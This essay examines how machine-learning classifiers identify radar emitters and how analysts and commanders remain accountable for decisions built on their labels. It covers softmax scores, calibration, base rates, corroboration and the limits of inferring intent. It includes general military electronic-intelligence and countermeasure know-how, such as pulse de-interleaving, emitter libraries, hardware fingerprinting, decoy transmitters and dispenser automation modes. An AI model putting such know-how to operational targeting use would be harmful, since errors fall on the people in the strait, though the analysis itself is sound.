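# Human accountability for intelligence decisions informed by machine-learning classifiers

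## From intercepted signal to analyst's judgement

Armed forces and intelligence agencies increasingly use machine-learning classifiers to help identify what their sensors pick up, such as radars, radios, buildings and people. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a received signal, to one of a set of categories, and the category it assigns is called the label. Most classifiers also give the label a numerical score, which people often read as a probability, though it may not be one. In many of these uses, the label is advice that an analyst weighs before a commander or official acts on the analyst's judgement. If the identification turns out to be wrong, somebody has to explain how it came about. Who should do so depends a good deal on how the label reached each person and what they could have done with it.

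Radar is a convenient example of how an intercepted signal leads to an analyst's judgement, because people have been identifying radars from their emissions for more than eighty years. Bernard (2009), in *Electronic Intelligence (ELINT) at NSA*, a short history from the US National Security Agency, traces the practice to the Second World War, when the Allies studied German and Japanese radars to evade, jam or deceive them. Bernard defines electronic intelligence as information drawn mainly from signals that contain no speech or text. An emitter is a device that transmits signals, such as a radar or a radio.

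### A pulse train off the coast

In an invented example, a listening post overlooks a strait used by fishing boats, merchant ships and a neighbouring state's warships. One night the duty analyst's screen shows a pulse train on a seaward bearing, which a classifier has labelled "fire-control radar, score 0.96". A fire-control radar follows a target closely enough to aim a gun or missile at it. The analyst can telephone a regional commander, who has a patrol vessel at sea. The classifier is not connected to any weapon or jammer.

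Several programs process the signal before that line appears. The antenna takes in all the radio energy that reaches it within its band, and a detector picks out the pulses, the short bursts in which most radars transmit. In *BladeSEI*, for example, White, Jones and colleagues (2026) imitated radars that sent pulses of 10 and 50 microseconds a thousand times a second. The receiver writes a short record for each pulse, usually with five entries: time of arrival, radio frequency, pulse width, angle of arrival and amplitude (Agnihotri and Kaur, 2026, *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings*).

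These records arrive in time order, with those from every emitter in range mixed together. According to the textbook *ELINT*, the analyst's first problem is to sort them by emitter, which engineers call de-interleaving. Older methods count the time differences between pulses and look for an interval that keeps recurring. This works well for a radar with a steady rhythm, but many modern radars vary the interval deliberately, and pulses also go missing. White and colleagues add that one software-defined radar, whose waveform is set by software, could imitate several different radars at once and so inflate the apparent number of emitters. Newer methods use a neural network to place similar pulses near each other and then look for clusters. Agnihotri and Kaur's version takes about 17 milliseconds to process 256 pulses, and clustering takes nearly 15 of those milliseconds.

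*Incremental Deinterleaving of Radar Emitters* (Scholl and Brüggenwirth, 2023) treats successful separation of radar pulses as a prerequisite for accurate classification. This matters to anyone who later has to defend a label, because the coastal classifier labels a group of pulses that another program put together. If that program merged pulses from the radars of two passing ships, the label describes an emitter that does not exist, and the classifier's score might be no lower as a result.

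Once the pulses are grouped, the system can measure properties that can't be measured from a single pulse. One is the pulse repetition interval, the time from one pulse to the next (its inverse is the pulse repetition frequency). Another is the scan, the pattern in which the antenna sweeps its beam. A ship's navigation radar turns at a steady rate, so its signal peaks at a distant receiver every few seconds, whereas a radar following one target keeps its beam on that target.

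### Library and classifier

The traditional way to identify an emitter is to look up these measurements in a library of the frequencies, pulse repetition, pulse widths and scan periods that known emitters use. Gupta, Hareesh and Mahla (2011), in *Electronic Warfare*, recount a three-step lookup that Ford and Middlebrook described in 1989. The program first compares the intercept with emitters known to operate in that place. If nothing matches, it searches a wider file of emitter types. If that also fails, it uses a file that gives only a suspected function and always returns an answer. Because every intercept gets some identification, an analyst who does not know which file produced it cannot tell whether the intercept closely matched a known emitter or matched nothing in the first two files.

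Library entries also overlap. Gupta and colleagues describe a radar with a pulse repetition frequency of 550 that can also run at 1,100 or 2,200, where its values may coincide with those of other radars. One remedy is to assign the disputed region to the emitter with the highest priority. People set those priorities before a mission, and Gupta and colleagues consider them subjective. If the coastal post worked this way, "fire-control radar" might mean only that the measurements fitted two radars and that somebody had ranked the more dangerous one first. Radars also drift from their recorded values as they age. Casterline, Watkins and colleagues (2022) point out in *Applications of Machine Learning for Electronic Warfare Emitter Identification and Resource Management* that the whole method depends on someone having observed the signal before.

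Every library match relies on an earlier judgement, usually by an intelligence analyst, that may be out of date. Bernard distinguishes technical electronic intelligence, which establishes how a signal is built, what the emitter does and which weapons it goes with, from operational electronic intelligence, which locates particular emitters and works out their patterns of use. Such results went into the warning receivers of American B-52 bombers in the Cold War. The US Air Force still turns intelligence on emitters into data files for its aircraft. In *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) found that it had designed this process for threats that changed slowly, and concluded that aircraft systems now need reprogramming within seconds to minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks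 to Hours* reports a large improvement, but one that is still well short of that speed.

Machine learning replaces the hand-written entries with patterns that a program extracts from example recordings. According to *A Generic Machine Learning Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprinting* (Hiles and Ahmad, 2025), specialists no longer have to define the telling features of each new kind of signal by hand, one method works for many kinds of emitter, and emitters can be identified from weaker signals. But developers need enough representative recordings, generally labelled with the correct answers. Hiles and Ahmad also warn that a network may learn to recognise background noise or a habit of transmission in the recordings instead of the emitter itself. They describe the outputs of the older, hand-built methods as fully explainable. An analyst who doubts a library match can read the entry and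 compare the numbers, but cannot check a neural network's output this way because the network has no such entry.

The score needs some explaining, since so much hangs on it later. As Casterline and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, the last layer of the network is coupled to a function called the normalised exponential. The layer produces one raw number, z, for each category in the training data, and the function turns these numbers into shares that add up to one:

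score of category k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

Suppose the coastal classifier has three categories, and the pulse train yields 5.0 for fire-control radar, 1.5 for navigation radar and 0.5 for air-surveillance radar. The exponentials are about 148.4, 4.5 and 1.6, which sum to 154.5, and the shares come out at 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. Now subtract 4 from each raw number. The shares stay exactly the same, because only the differences between the raw numbers count. The 0.96 is a comparison among three options, and a signal that fitted all of them badly could still score 0.96 on the one it fitted least badly. (Turning the score into a probability also requires knowing how common fire-control radars are in the strait.)

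A program of this sort is a closed-set classifier, which must assign every input to one of its trained categories, even an input that belongs to none of them. An open-set classifier can also return "none of the known categories". Casterline and colleagues worked towards open-set recognition by training a network to map each signal to a point in an abstract space, with signals of the same class close together and signals of different classes further apart by at least a set margin. An unfamiliar kind of signal can then appear away from the known clusters. Hiles and Ahmad note that the vast majority of research on machine-learned radio fingerprints still assumes a closed set.

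### From type to unit, and the questions beyond

A radar can be identified by its function, such as "fire-control radar", or more narrowly by its emitter type, meaning a model or class of equipment. The narrowest identification is of the unit, one particular piece of that equipment. *Specific Emitter identification for Radar Signals*, an entry in Emsopedia, an online encyclopedia of electromagnetic operations, gives a worked example. Ordinary identification yields the type "Furuno DRS12A", which the system's database associates with the French Floréal-class frigates. A closer measurement of the same emission yields serial number 00823, which identifies the ship as the *Vendémiaire*.

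That closer measurement is specific emitter identification, also called radio-frequency fingerprinting. It relies on small, unintended variations that each transmitter's hardware leaves in its signal. According to Emsopedia, there are about 200 characteristics, and operators build the reference database by observing the same radar repeatedly over several missions. Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2011 that most receiving systems could not tell apart emitters of the same type. This remains difficult because the received signal also carries traces of the receiver and the surroundings, and a classifier may learn those instead, as White and colleagues explain. Radios pose further problems because they use a great variety of waveforms and network protocols, according to Emsopedia's *Specific Emitter Identification for Comm Signals*.

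The frigate example relies on two inferences that may both be sound but are not measurements of the signal. Furuno sells marine radars commercially, so identifying the class of warship from the radar type requires knowing which vessels in the area carry that model. Identifying the ship as the *Vendémiaire* from a serial number assumes that nobody has since moved the radar to another ship.

US military doctrine sets out a similar series of steps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020) describes an "electromagnetic order of battle", a catalogue of the emitters and receivers in an area. The people who compile it characterise the signals, link each device to the system and platform it supports, locate it and, "where possible", determine its role in the wider organisation. These steps do not include determining intent, and the doctrine covers all emitters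 "regardless of origin or intentions". Adding intent, and separating type from unit, gives six questions that may need answering when identifying an emitter.

| Question | Evidence that bears on it | State of the coastal example |
|---|---|---|
| What signal? | Frequency, pulse width, pulse interval, scan | A measured pulse train on one bearing |
| What emitter type? | Library match or classifier label | "Fire-control radar, score 0.96"; no model |
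| Which unit? | Specific emitter identification against earlier recordings | Unknown |
| On what platform? | Position, sightings, ships' own identity broadcasts | Unknown |
| Operated by whom? | Communications, ship registers, known deployments | Unknown |
| With what intent? | Conduct over time, orders, political context | Unknown |

The label is direct evidence of the emitter type but of nothing below it in the table. The analyst must judge the rest, and much of that work is looking for corroboration, meaning support from evidence that does not depend on the label, such as a camera image of the vessel. Running the same classifier on the same pulses at a second console would not provide it. The analyst then sends the commander an assessment, for example that a fire-control radar is probably active on that bearing, that its platform and operator are unknown, and that no other sign of hostile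 action has appeared. The commander may then wait, send the patrol vessel to look, or raise the alert. The Joint Chiefs of Staff present their doctrine as official advice and add that the commander's judgement is "paramount in all situations".

### Hours or milliseconds

The time available for this work depends on what the signal is for. In electronic intelligence the analyst often has hours or longer. Station HYPO's *SIGINT Data Processing and Exploitation* describes how the National Security Agency came to report the locations of threatening emitters to forces in the field within hours of intercept, which it presents as quick. In electronic warfare, the military use of radio energy to detect, deceive or disrupt an opponent, the time available can depend on how fast the opponent acts. Casterline and colleagues describe countermeasures that must adapt in milliseconds or microseconds. On that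 scale, even the 17 milliseconds that Agnihotri and Kaur need just to separate 256 pulses is long, and there is no time for a human check.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish signals intelligence, which includes electronic intelligence, from electronic support, the listening side of electronic warfare, by who tasks the sensor, for what and why. The equipment may be the same. An operational commander tasks electronic support for immediate purposes such as recognising or avoiding a threat, while intelligence authorities, or a commander to whom they have delegated the power, task signals intelligence. The doctrine gives collected data "two lives", first as unprocessed information for the forces on the spot and then as intelligence that analysts retain and work through. The same label can be used in both, so a crew may act on it hours before an analyst finds that it was wrong.

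Whether a label serves as advice or triggers an action depends on how people have set up the system around it. The ALE-47, a dispenser that releases decoys from military aircraft, can work either way. It uses data from warning receivers to select a response, according to BAE Systems' *ALE-47 Airborne Countermeasures Dispenser System*. The briefing *ALE 47* describes who does what in each mode. In manual operation, the aircrew decide they need countermeasures and pick a preprogrammed response. In semi-automatic operation, the system analyses the threat data and selects the type, number, pattern and timing of the decoys, and the aircrew consent to release. In fully automatic operation, the system also gives the consent. The identification of the threat could be identical in the last two modes, but it is a recommendation to the aircrew in semi-automatic operation and triggers the release in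 fully automatic operation.

In semi-automatic operation, the crew have a real power to refuse, but they receive a finished proposal and may have only moments to consider it. A label can also take effect well before anyone sees it. Casterline and colleagues suggest that machine learning might discard low-priority detections early to reduce the load on later processors. Those removals would be final even in a post like the coastal one, where every label on the screen is officially advice, because the analyst cannot question a detection that never reached the screen.

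Vedula and colleagues recommend that the Air Force go further, towards what they call cognitive electronic warfare, in which learning algorithms let an aircraft reprogram itself and counter new threats in flight. This would remove the time analysts now have to examine a new signal before it enters the library.

### Authority, accountability and cause

This section distinguishes authority, accountability and causal responsibility, which people confuse in ordinary speech. Authority is the recognised power to accept, reject or change a judgement or decision. Accountability is the duty to explain a judgement or decision to someone who can impose consequences. Causal responsibility means only having made a contribution without which the outcome would have been different.

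Suppose the pulse train came from a fishing boat's navigation radar, and the patrol vessel, sent to intercept a supposed warship, collided with the boat in the dark. The analyst had authority over the assessment and the commander over the patrol vessel, and each must account to a superior for how they used it. The engineers who chose the training recordings, and whoever gave the classifier three categories and no "unknown", also helped cause the collision, but they had no authority over what happened that night. The classifier contributed too, but it has no superior and no duty to explain itself, and nobody can discipline it.

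A person may be accountable for a mistake or judgement without having caused it or having had a practical way to change it. A commander, for example, may have to answer for a subordinate's mistake. An analyst may have full formal authority to reject a label but lack the time, raw measurements or independent evidence needed to do so. The analyst is then still accountable for a judgement that the classifier's label has in practice determined.

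## What a classifier label proves about identity and intent

The coastal analyst may one day have to defend an assessment that began as the line "fire-control radar, score 0.96". Quoting the score will not be enough, because it is less informative about this signal than it appears. The chance that the label is right depends heavily on how many fire-control radars operate in the strait, which the classifier does not measure.

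### What the score measures

The classifier computes its scores with the normalised exponential function, which engineers usually call softmax. Softmax divides each category's exponential by the sum of them all, so the scores add up to one for any signal. If the pulse train came from a weather radar, for which the coastal classifier has no category, softmax would still divide all the confidence among fire-control, navigation and air-surveillance radar. *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) explains that this makes sense only if the categories are collectively exhaustive, so that one of them has to be right. The coastal classifier's categories are not exhaustive in a strait open to any ship.

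The overall level of the raw numbers, z, might have distinguished the weather radar, but softmax uses only the differences between them. Suppose a familiar fire-control radar yields 5.0, 1.5 and 0.5, and the weather radar yields −1.0, −4.5 and −5.5, each six lower. Softmax gives both radars a score of 0.96. One remedy is to train the network with a separate sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), for each category, so that a signal can score low in all of them. The sigmoid of 5.0 is 0.99 and that of −1.0 is 0.27, so a system that required at least 0.5 would label the weather radar "unknown". *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification* used a threshold of this kind.

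Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting*, describe another measure, the energy score, which in its simplest form is −log Σ exp(z_j). It comes to about −5.0 for the familiar signal and about 1.0 for the weather radar, and a higher value suggests a less familiar input. Somebody still has to decide how high is too high. Engineers often tune such detectors on examples of unfamiliar inputs, and Mondal and Sundaramoorthi point out that representative signals from unknown transmitters are impractical to collect in advance. (How often classifiers fail on unknown emitters is a matter for tests.)

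### Calibration

Now suppose that the emitter does belong to one of the three categories. Whether 0.96 can be read as "96% likely to be right" depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p,

P(label is correct | score = p) = p

Nine in ten labels with a score of 0.9 should be correct, but softmax does not guarantee this. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that softmax output has the form of a probability distribution but is not necessarily the true one, and that networks are often overconfident. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) concludes that only a low measured calibration error justifies treating scores as probabilities.

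To measure that error, engineers group test predictions by score and compare each group's average score with its share of correct predictions. If 1,000 test signals scored about 0.96 and the classifier got 800 right, the gap is about 0.16. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo and colleagues found that calibration had worsened even as networks made fewer mistakes, and that a simple correction called temperature scaling was often the most effective. Temperature scaling divides all the raw numbers by one constant, T, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the coastal classifier's 5.0, 1.5 and 0.5 become 2.5, 0.75 and 0.25, and the top score falls from 0.96 to 0.78. The order of the categories stays the same, so the classifier makes the same mistakes with less confidence. *MUSE* (2026), a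 study of sensing with millimetre radio waves, found its classifiers overconfident on all four datasets, and temperature scaling cut the calibration error by 45 to 70%.

The quality of the correction depends on the recordings used to choose T. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier work in which both accuracy and calibration deteriorated under distribution shift, a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it is used on. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes the same problem in radar detectors, the programs that decide whether an echo contains a target. These detectors tend to become overconfident when echoes in the field differ from those in training, so an operator who estimates the error rate from their average confidence will underestimate it. This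 matters at the coastal post, where nobody supplies the correct answers and the scores may be the only ongoing indication of the classifier's performance.

Calibration also describes a set of labels, not any single label. Labels with a score of 0.96 could be right 96% of the time overall, but far less often for fishing boats if fishing boats were rare in the test data.

### The base rate in the strait

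Suppose that 1 in 200 intercepts in the strait comes from a fire-control radar. This is the base rate, meaning how common a category is among the inputs the classifier receives in use. Suppose also that the classifier correctly labels 95% of fire-control radars and wrongly gives the same label to 2% of everything else. Out of 20,000 intercepts, 100 come from fire-control radars, and the classifier labels 95 of them correctly. It also gives the label to 398 of the other 19,900. The analyst therefore sees the label 493 times, and it is right 95 times, or about 19% of the time.

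Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line. With R for "a fire-control radar is present" and L for "the classifier gives that label",

P(R | L) = P(L | R) P(R) / [P(L | R) P(R) + P(L | not R) P(not R)] = (0.95 × 0.005) / (0.95 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.995) ≈ 0.19

The classifier in this example is good. If half the signals in its acceptance test had come from fire-control radars, its label would have been right 98% of the time, and a developer could truthfully have reported that figure. The error rates are the same in the test and in the example, but the number of harmless signals that the classifier could mislabel is different.

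Intelligence services knew of this problem long before neural networks. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter written for intelligence analysts, describes a pilot who identifies an attacking jet as Cambodian. In tests on a sample that was half Cambodian and half Vietnamese, the pilot was right 80% of the time. But 85% of the jets in the area were Vietnamese, so the probability that the attacker was Cambodian was only 41%, not the 80% that people commonly answer. The same arithmetic limits any search for something rare, such as a search of phone records for a few suspects.

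The base rate is itself an estimate, and the label's reliability depends heavily on it. If a naval exercise raised the share of fire-control radars to 1 in 20, the same label would be right about 71% of the time. An analyst who knows about the exercise has information that the classifier lacks. The absence of a label is far more reliable. At the original base rate, only about 1 in 3,900 intercepts without the label comes from a fire-control radar. The classifier has missed these, and no alert draws attention to them.

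### Corroboration and double counting

The effect of further evidence is easier to follow in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Before the label, the odds that a fire-control radar is present are 1 to 199. The label is 47.5 times more likely if the radar is present than if it is not (0.95 divided by 0.02). Multiplying the odds by that ratio gives about 1 to 4.2, which is the same 19% probability as before.

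Suppose a coastal camera then picks out a vessel with what looks like a tracking antenna. If the camera gives this result for 60% of vessels with a fire-control radar and 3% of the others, the result is 20 times as likely when the radar is present as when it is absent. The odds rise to almost 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%.

The calculation assumes that the camera and the classifier do not misidentify the same vessels. If most of the vessels the classifier mislabelled as warships were coastguard cutters, and cutters also looked like warships in the camera's images, the image would deserve much less weight, even though it came from a different sensor. An analyst therefore has to ask how often the second source would agree with the label when the label is wrong.

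A report that merely repeats the label would match it whether or not the label was correct, so its ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. This can happen when the post's label goes into a regional database and a summary of the database comes back to the analyst as "a second report of fire-control radar". An analyst who mistook the summary for a new observation as good as the original would wrongly raise the probability to 92%. Many pairs of sources are only partly independent, such as two classifiers trained on the same recordings. The table assumes that a second classifier confirms 95% of the first one's correct labels and half of its false ones.

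| What the analyst counts | Odds | Probability of a fire-control radar |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 1 to 199 | 0.5% |
| The label | 1 to 4.2 | 19% |
| The label and a partly dependent second classifier | 1 to 2.2 | 31% |
| The label and the independent camera image | 4.8 to 1 | 83% |
| The label, wrongly counted twice | 11.3 to 1 | 92% |

Avoiding double counting requires knowing where each report came from, and reports do not always preserve that information. US commanders were preparing to board a cargo ship because of a report "formatted like any other" before officials found that a chatbot had invented the report's central claim, according to CNN reporting relayed in The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026).

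### From the signal to its operator

Even the 83% applies only to the type of radar. An analyst may also have to answer questions about the signal, unit, platform, operator and intent, and each needs its own evidence because a correct answer to one doesn't guarantee a correct answer to the next.

A decoy can transmit the pulses of a fire-control radar from an unmanned barge. The receiver and classifier would measure and describe the pulses correctly, but there would be no fire-control radar. Bearings from a second receiver would locate the transmitter, and an image or a radar track would show whether anything there could plausibly carry the real equipment. Tests using deliberate imitations give some idea of how hard it is to fool a classifier.

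The analyst can check the emitter type by asking which other types would produce the same measured frequency, pulse interval and scan. This is also the best chance of catching an emitter that belongs to none of the categories the classifier was trained on.

The evidence that a signal came from a particular transmitter is a hardware fingerprint that matches an earlier recording. Hiles and Ahmad consider such fingerprints difficult to spoof or disguise, which makes them useful against decoys if someone has already recorded the genuine transmitter. They also describe a more modest task, deciding whether two emissions came from the same transmitter without naming it. An analyst could use this to establish that tonight's radar is the one heard last Tuesday. But because the signal also carries traces of the receiver, a fingerprint taken by one receiver may not match one taken by another.

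As with the *Vendémiaire*, even a perfect fingerprint identifies the right ship only if nobody has moved the radar. Crossed bearings or a camera image can show what is carrying the radar now. A ship's identity broadcast is weaker evidence, because the crew can switch it off or falsify it.

A label that identifies a type of equipment may not identify its operator, because states export military equipment and opponents capture it. The Japan Ministry of Defense (2025) describes the Chinese aircraft carrier *Liaoning* as "Kuznetsov-class", a class named after a Russian ship. Someone who inferred the owner from the class alone could pick the wrong navy. A captured radar is harder to attribute, because its type and fingerprint stay the same when its operator changes. Evidence about the people using it, such as intercepted communications, is more likely to reveal the change.

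Doubt accumulates along such a chain. If the radar type is 83% likely, the vessel on camera is 90% likely to be the one carrying it, and that vessel is 90% likely to belong to the neighbouring state's navy, the whole account is about 67% likely. Each figure must assume that the previous steps are true. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* warns that people tend to average the steps instead of multiplying them, so a likely step seems to make up for a doubtful one. Averaging four steps at 70% each gives 70%, when the correct figure is 24%. A detailed account of a named warship and its crew can therefore sound more convincing than "a fire-control radar is probably active", although it must be less probable.

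### Why the waveform does not settle intent

Intent belongs to the people operating the radar, who can change their minds without touching it. A better receiver will measure frequency and pulse interval better, because those are properties of the signal, but it won't measure intent. Suppose a crew begins tracking the patrol vessel as an exercise and then receives an order to fire. For some seconds the pulses stay exactly the same, so no receiver could detect the change in intent from them.

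More training data would not remove the problem. To build an intent classifier, developers would need recordings labeled with the correct intent, and nearly identical waveforms would appear under "training", "routine watch", "warning" and "attack". A network could learn little more from the waveforms alone than how often each intent occurred in the recordings. An attacker may also transmit nothing and aim with a camera or another ship's data.

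In December 2025, the Chinese and Japanese governments disagreed about the purpose of a radar beam during an encounter between their aircraft. According to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *Radar Illumination of JASDF Aircraft by Chinese Military Aircraft* (2025), J-15 fighters from the *Liaoning* intermittently directed their radar at Japanese F-15s southeast of Okinawa, for about three minutes in the afternoon and again for about half an hour in the evening. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on December 8, 2025* (2025) rejected the accusation and maintained that carrier aircraft of all countries commonly switch on search radar in flight training as a normal safety measure.

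In *Remarks by Defense Minister against China's Claims on the Radar Incident* (2025), Japan's defense ministry acknowledged that a fighter's radar serves for both searching and fire control, and that a pilot who detects the beam "cannot clearly discern its intended purpose". The ministry argued that, because of this ambiguity, a crew concerned with safety would not illuminate another aircraft intermittently, and it therefore judged this "a dangerous act". That is a reasonable inference about conduct, but not a finding that the pilots meant to fire. The two governments also disagreed about whether China had given adequate notice of its training and whether the Japanese jets had intruded on it. Better measurements of the beam would not have resolved either dispute.

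Outsiders had even less evidence. Naval News' *Japan Protests After Chinese J-15 Figthers Lock Radar on JASDF Jets* (2025) reported that Japan's defence minister did not specify the type of radar used. Analysts said this was probably to avoid revealing which frequencies Japan can detect. When a state keeps its evidence secret, even for good reasons, others find it harder to check the judgement based on that evidence.

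### What radar mode and behaviour add

An experienced electronic-warfare officer might object that this argument puts too much weight on a single pulse train. Officers watch emitters over time, and a radar that stops sweeping to track one target has changed its behaviour in a way that matters. Such a change does carry information about the radar's purpose. The table uses invented figures to illustrate how much, applying Bayes' rule to the probability of each purpose before tracking begins and the probability of tracking under each purpose.

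| Purpose | Before | Chance of tracking | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% | 30% | 58% |
| Routine watch | 40% | 5% | 8% |
| Warning | 9% | 90% | 31% |
| Attack | 1% | 90% | 3% |

Attack is now more than three times as likely as it was before the radar began tracking, and a commander would be foolish to ignore that. Routine watch is nearly ruled out. But warning is still nine times as likely as attack, just as it was before. Radar mode only helps distinguish between purposes that call for different modes, and a crew would track the patrol vessel whether they wanted to frighten it or sink it.

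To tell a warning from an attack, the analyst needs behaviour that differs between them, and sometimes the best way to get that evidence is to prompt a response. In March 2026 a Chinese corvette directed its fire-control radar at the Philippine frigate BRP *Miguel Malvar* near Sabina Shoal, according to Defense News' *Chinese corvette recently trained its weapons on Philippine frigate, officials confirm* (2026). The frigate's crew issued a radio challenge, and the corvette switched the radar off. If a crew giving a warning were twelve times more likely to switch it off when challenged than a crew about to fire, the odds in favour of a warning would rise from 9:1 to 108:1. Further analysis of the radar pulses could not have supplied this evidence, but getting it took time and required the Filipino crew to hold their fire while they waited.

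*Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (Mellen, 2000), a US Navy training course, gives the strongest case for reading intent from a radar. In its scenario, *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, a cruiser is 300 nautical miles off the coast of a hostile "Nation Q", which has broken off relations with the United States and threatened its neighbours. The ship's receiver picks up an emission from that direction and classifies it as coming from a Nation Q attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship missiles. The aircraft keeps approaching, and near the edge of its missile range, its radar switches from searching to tracking a single target. The officer on watch determines hostile intent under the rules of engagement and has the aircraft shot down.

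That decision is defensible given everything in the scenario, but the radar label supplies only part of the case for it. The political crisis raises the probability of attack before any signal arrives, and the aircraft's course and range raise it further. If the same radar made the same change of mode during a joint exercise, nobody would shoot. The label also combines several questions. A radar library can identify a type of aircraft radar, but "Nation Q" is a claim about who is flying the aircraft. The bearing supports that claim but doesn't prove it. Readers of the course material then learn that the pilot was indeed preparing to launch, which the officer could not have known.

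"Hostile intent" in the scenario is also a finding made under rules that let the officer act before the pilot's purpose is certain. An opponent who knows the rules can exploit them. After the encounter at Sabina Shoal, a Philippine admiral said the Chinese were trying "to force us to fire the first shot". On that reading, the corvette's crew wanted the frigate's crew to infer an attack, and a system that treated tracking as proof of hostile intent would have produced that inference.

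So the objection is largely right. Mode and behaviour can greatly change the probability of an attack, especially when observed over hours and combined with other evidence, and an analyst who left them out would be negligent. But how much they change it depends on assumptions about what people with different purposes would do. The analyst must be able to state those assumptions, because the classifier does not test them.

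### Prediction and judgement

The commander cannot decide what to do from a probability alone, even a correct one, because the decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. It therefore requires both what Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, call prediction, which is filling in missing information from available data, and what they call judgement, which is deciding what outcomes are worth. In their terms, a classifier label is a prediction, and so is the analyst's estimate that a fire-control radar is probably active, although intelligence services would normally call that estimate a judgement.

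The relation between the two is simple to derive. Let p be the probability that the radar is present, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and holding back risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose the commander is deciding whether to send the patrol vessel to look, and considers missing a real fire-control radar ten times worse than a wasted trip. The threshold is then 1/11, or about 9%, and the label alone, at 19%, is enough. Now suppose the commander is deciding whether to have the emitter jammed, and considers blinding a ferry's navigation radar at night ten times worse than leaving a real fire-control radar alone. The threshold is then 10/11, or about 91%, and the label and camera image together, at 83%, fall short. Mistakenly counting the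 label twice would give 92%, just above the threshold, and could lead the commander to jam a ferry's radar.

Whether a commander should act on a label depends on how much harm a mistake either way would do, as well as on how likely the label is to be correct. A commander can therefore be right to act on a label that is probably wrong, or to hold back on one that is probably correct. "The system was 96% confident" is an incomplete defence of either decision, even if the 96% was accurate, because it leaves out the potential harm.

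Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that as machines make prediction easier, human judgement becomes more valuable, particularly in war, where data are often poor and values are in dispute. People can automate a decision when they can specify in advance which action should follow from which conditions, and one judgement then governs many cases. In their view, intelligence decisions mostly cannot be automated this way and need people to guide and check the machine's output. Militaries already write such instructions in advance as rules of engagement, and a machine could apply them more consistently than a tired officer where the conditions are measurable, such as an aircraft's range. The case for automation is much weaker where one of the conditions is hostile intent, because somebody must still decide what counts as evidence of it.

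Somebody may also have made part of the judgement earlier than the commander realises. The coastal classifier misses 5% of fire-control radars and mislabels 2% of other signals because somebody chose a setting that produced those rates. A more cautious setting might have missed fewer radars but raised more false alarms. Whoever chose the setting weighed missing a warship against wrongly suspecting a fishing boat, perhaps without thinking of it that way, before the analyst came on duty.

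## Tests of machine-learning emitter classifiers

The error rates used so far for the coastal post were invented. Engineers measure real ones by recording transmitters whose identity they already know and counting how often a classifier identifies them correctly. Several recent tests concern specific emitter identification, where the classifier must tell apart individual transmitters, often of the same model. That is harder than recognising a type such as "fire-control radar", so the accuracy figures do not apply to the coastal label. The ways these classifiers fail are more likely to apply, because a type classifier also gets its signals through noise, over a changing path and from one particular receiver.

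### Sixty-four radios and the same few mistakes

In *Evaluation of Confusion Behaviors in SEI Models* (2025), researchers at the Virginia Tech National Security Institute tested classifiers on 64 inexpensive radios of one model. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, partly funded the work. The radios all shared one antenna, and four receivers recorded them from about three metres away in a laboratory. The researchers trained four neural networks with different internal designs on up to 78,125 short recordings of each radio. A fifth classifier, an ensemble, combined the other four. The researchers then added artificial noise to the test recordings, so that the signal ranged from 10,000 times as strong as the noise to a tenth as strong.

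Most studies of this kind report only how often the classifier is right. This one examined the errors using a confusion matrix, a grid showing how often the classifier attributed each radio's signals to each of the 64 radios. As the noise rose, many of the networks chose only about 10% of the radios, roughly six, whichever radio was transmitting, whereas random errors would have been scattered across the grid. Radios 11, 17 and 54 were the most common predictions for every architecture.

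The researchers' preferred explanation is that the features the networks learned from the three radios also fit much of the rest of the set. They thought it unlikely that each network had simply learned a guessing strategy that beat chance, because different networks would probably not have settled on the same radios. They had treated the three radios like all the others, and they left the cause to future work. More training data made the networks more accurate but did not remove the pattern, and the mistakes stayed somewhat predictable even with very little noise.

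This makes a second classifier less useful for confirming a label. Suppose that two classifiers each name the right radio half the time, independently of each other. If their mistakes were spread evenly over the other 63 radios, a name they agreed on would be right about 98% of the time. If all their mistakes fell on the same six radios, an agreed name would be right about 85% of the time overall, but only about 36% of the time when it was one of those six. (An agreed name outside the six would always be right in this simplified case.) How much an agreement should count therefore depends on the label, and the analyst can judge that only if given the confusion matrix as well as the accuracy figure.

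The experiment shows that using a different architecture is not enough to make a second classifier independent. All the networks learned from recordings of the same radios, so the experiment does not show that classifiers trained on separate recordings would share mistakes.

The networks were also very inaccurate, which limits how far anyone should generalise from them. On a single recording they were right between 1% and 12% of the time, when blind guessing would be right 1.6% of the time. But each recording was only 128 samples long, and combining 244 successive recordings, about a second of signal, raised accuracy so much that, at low noise, the worst classifier using combined recordings beat the best one using single recordings. Combining helps most when the mistakes are scattered rather than repeated, because scattered mistakes cancel out.

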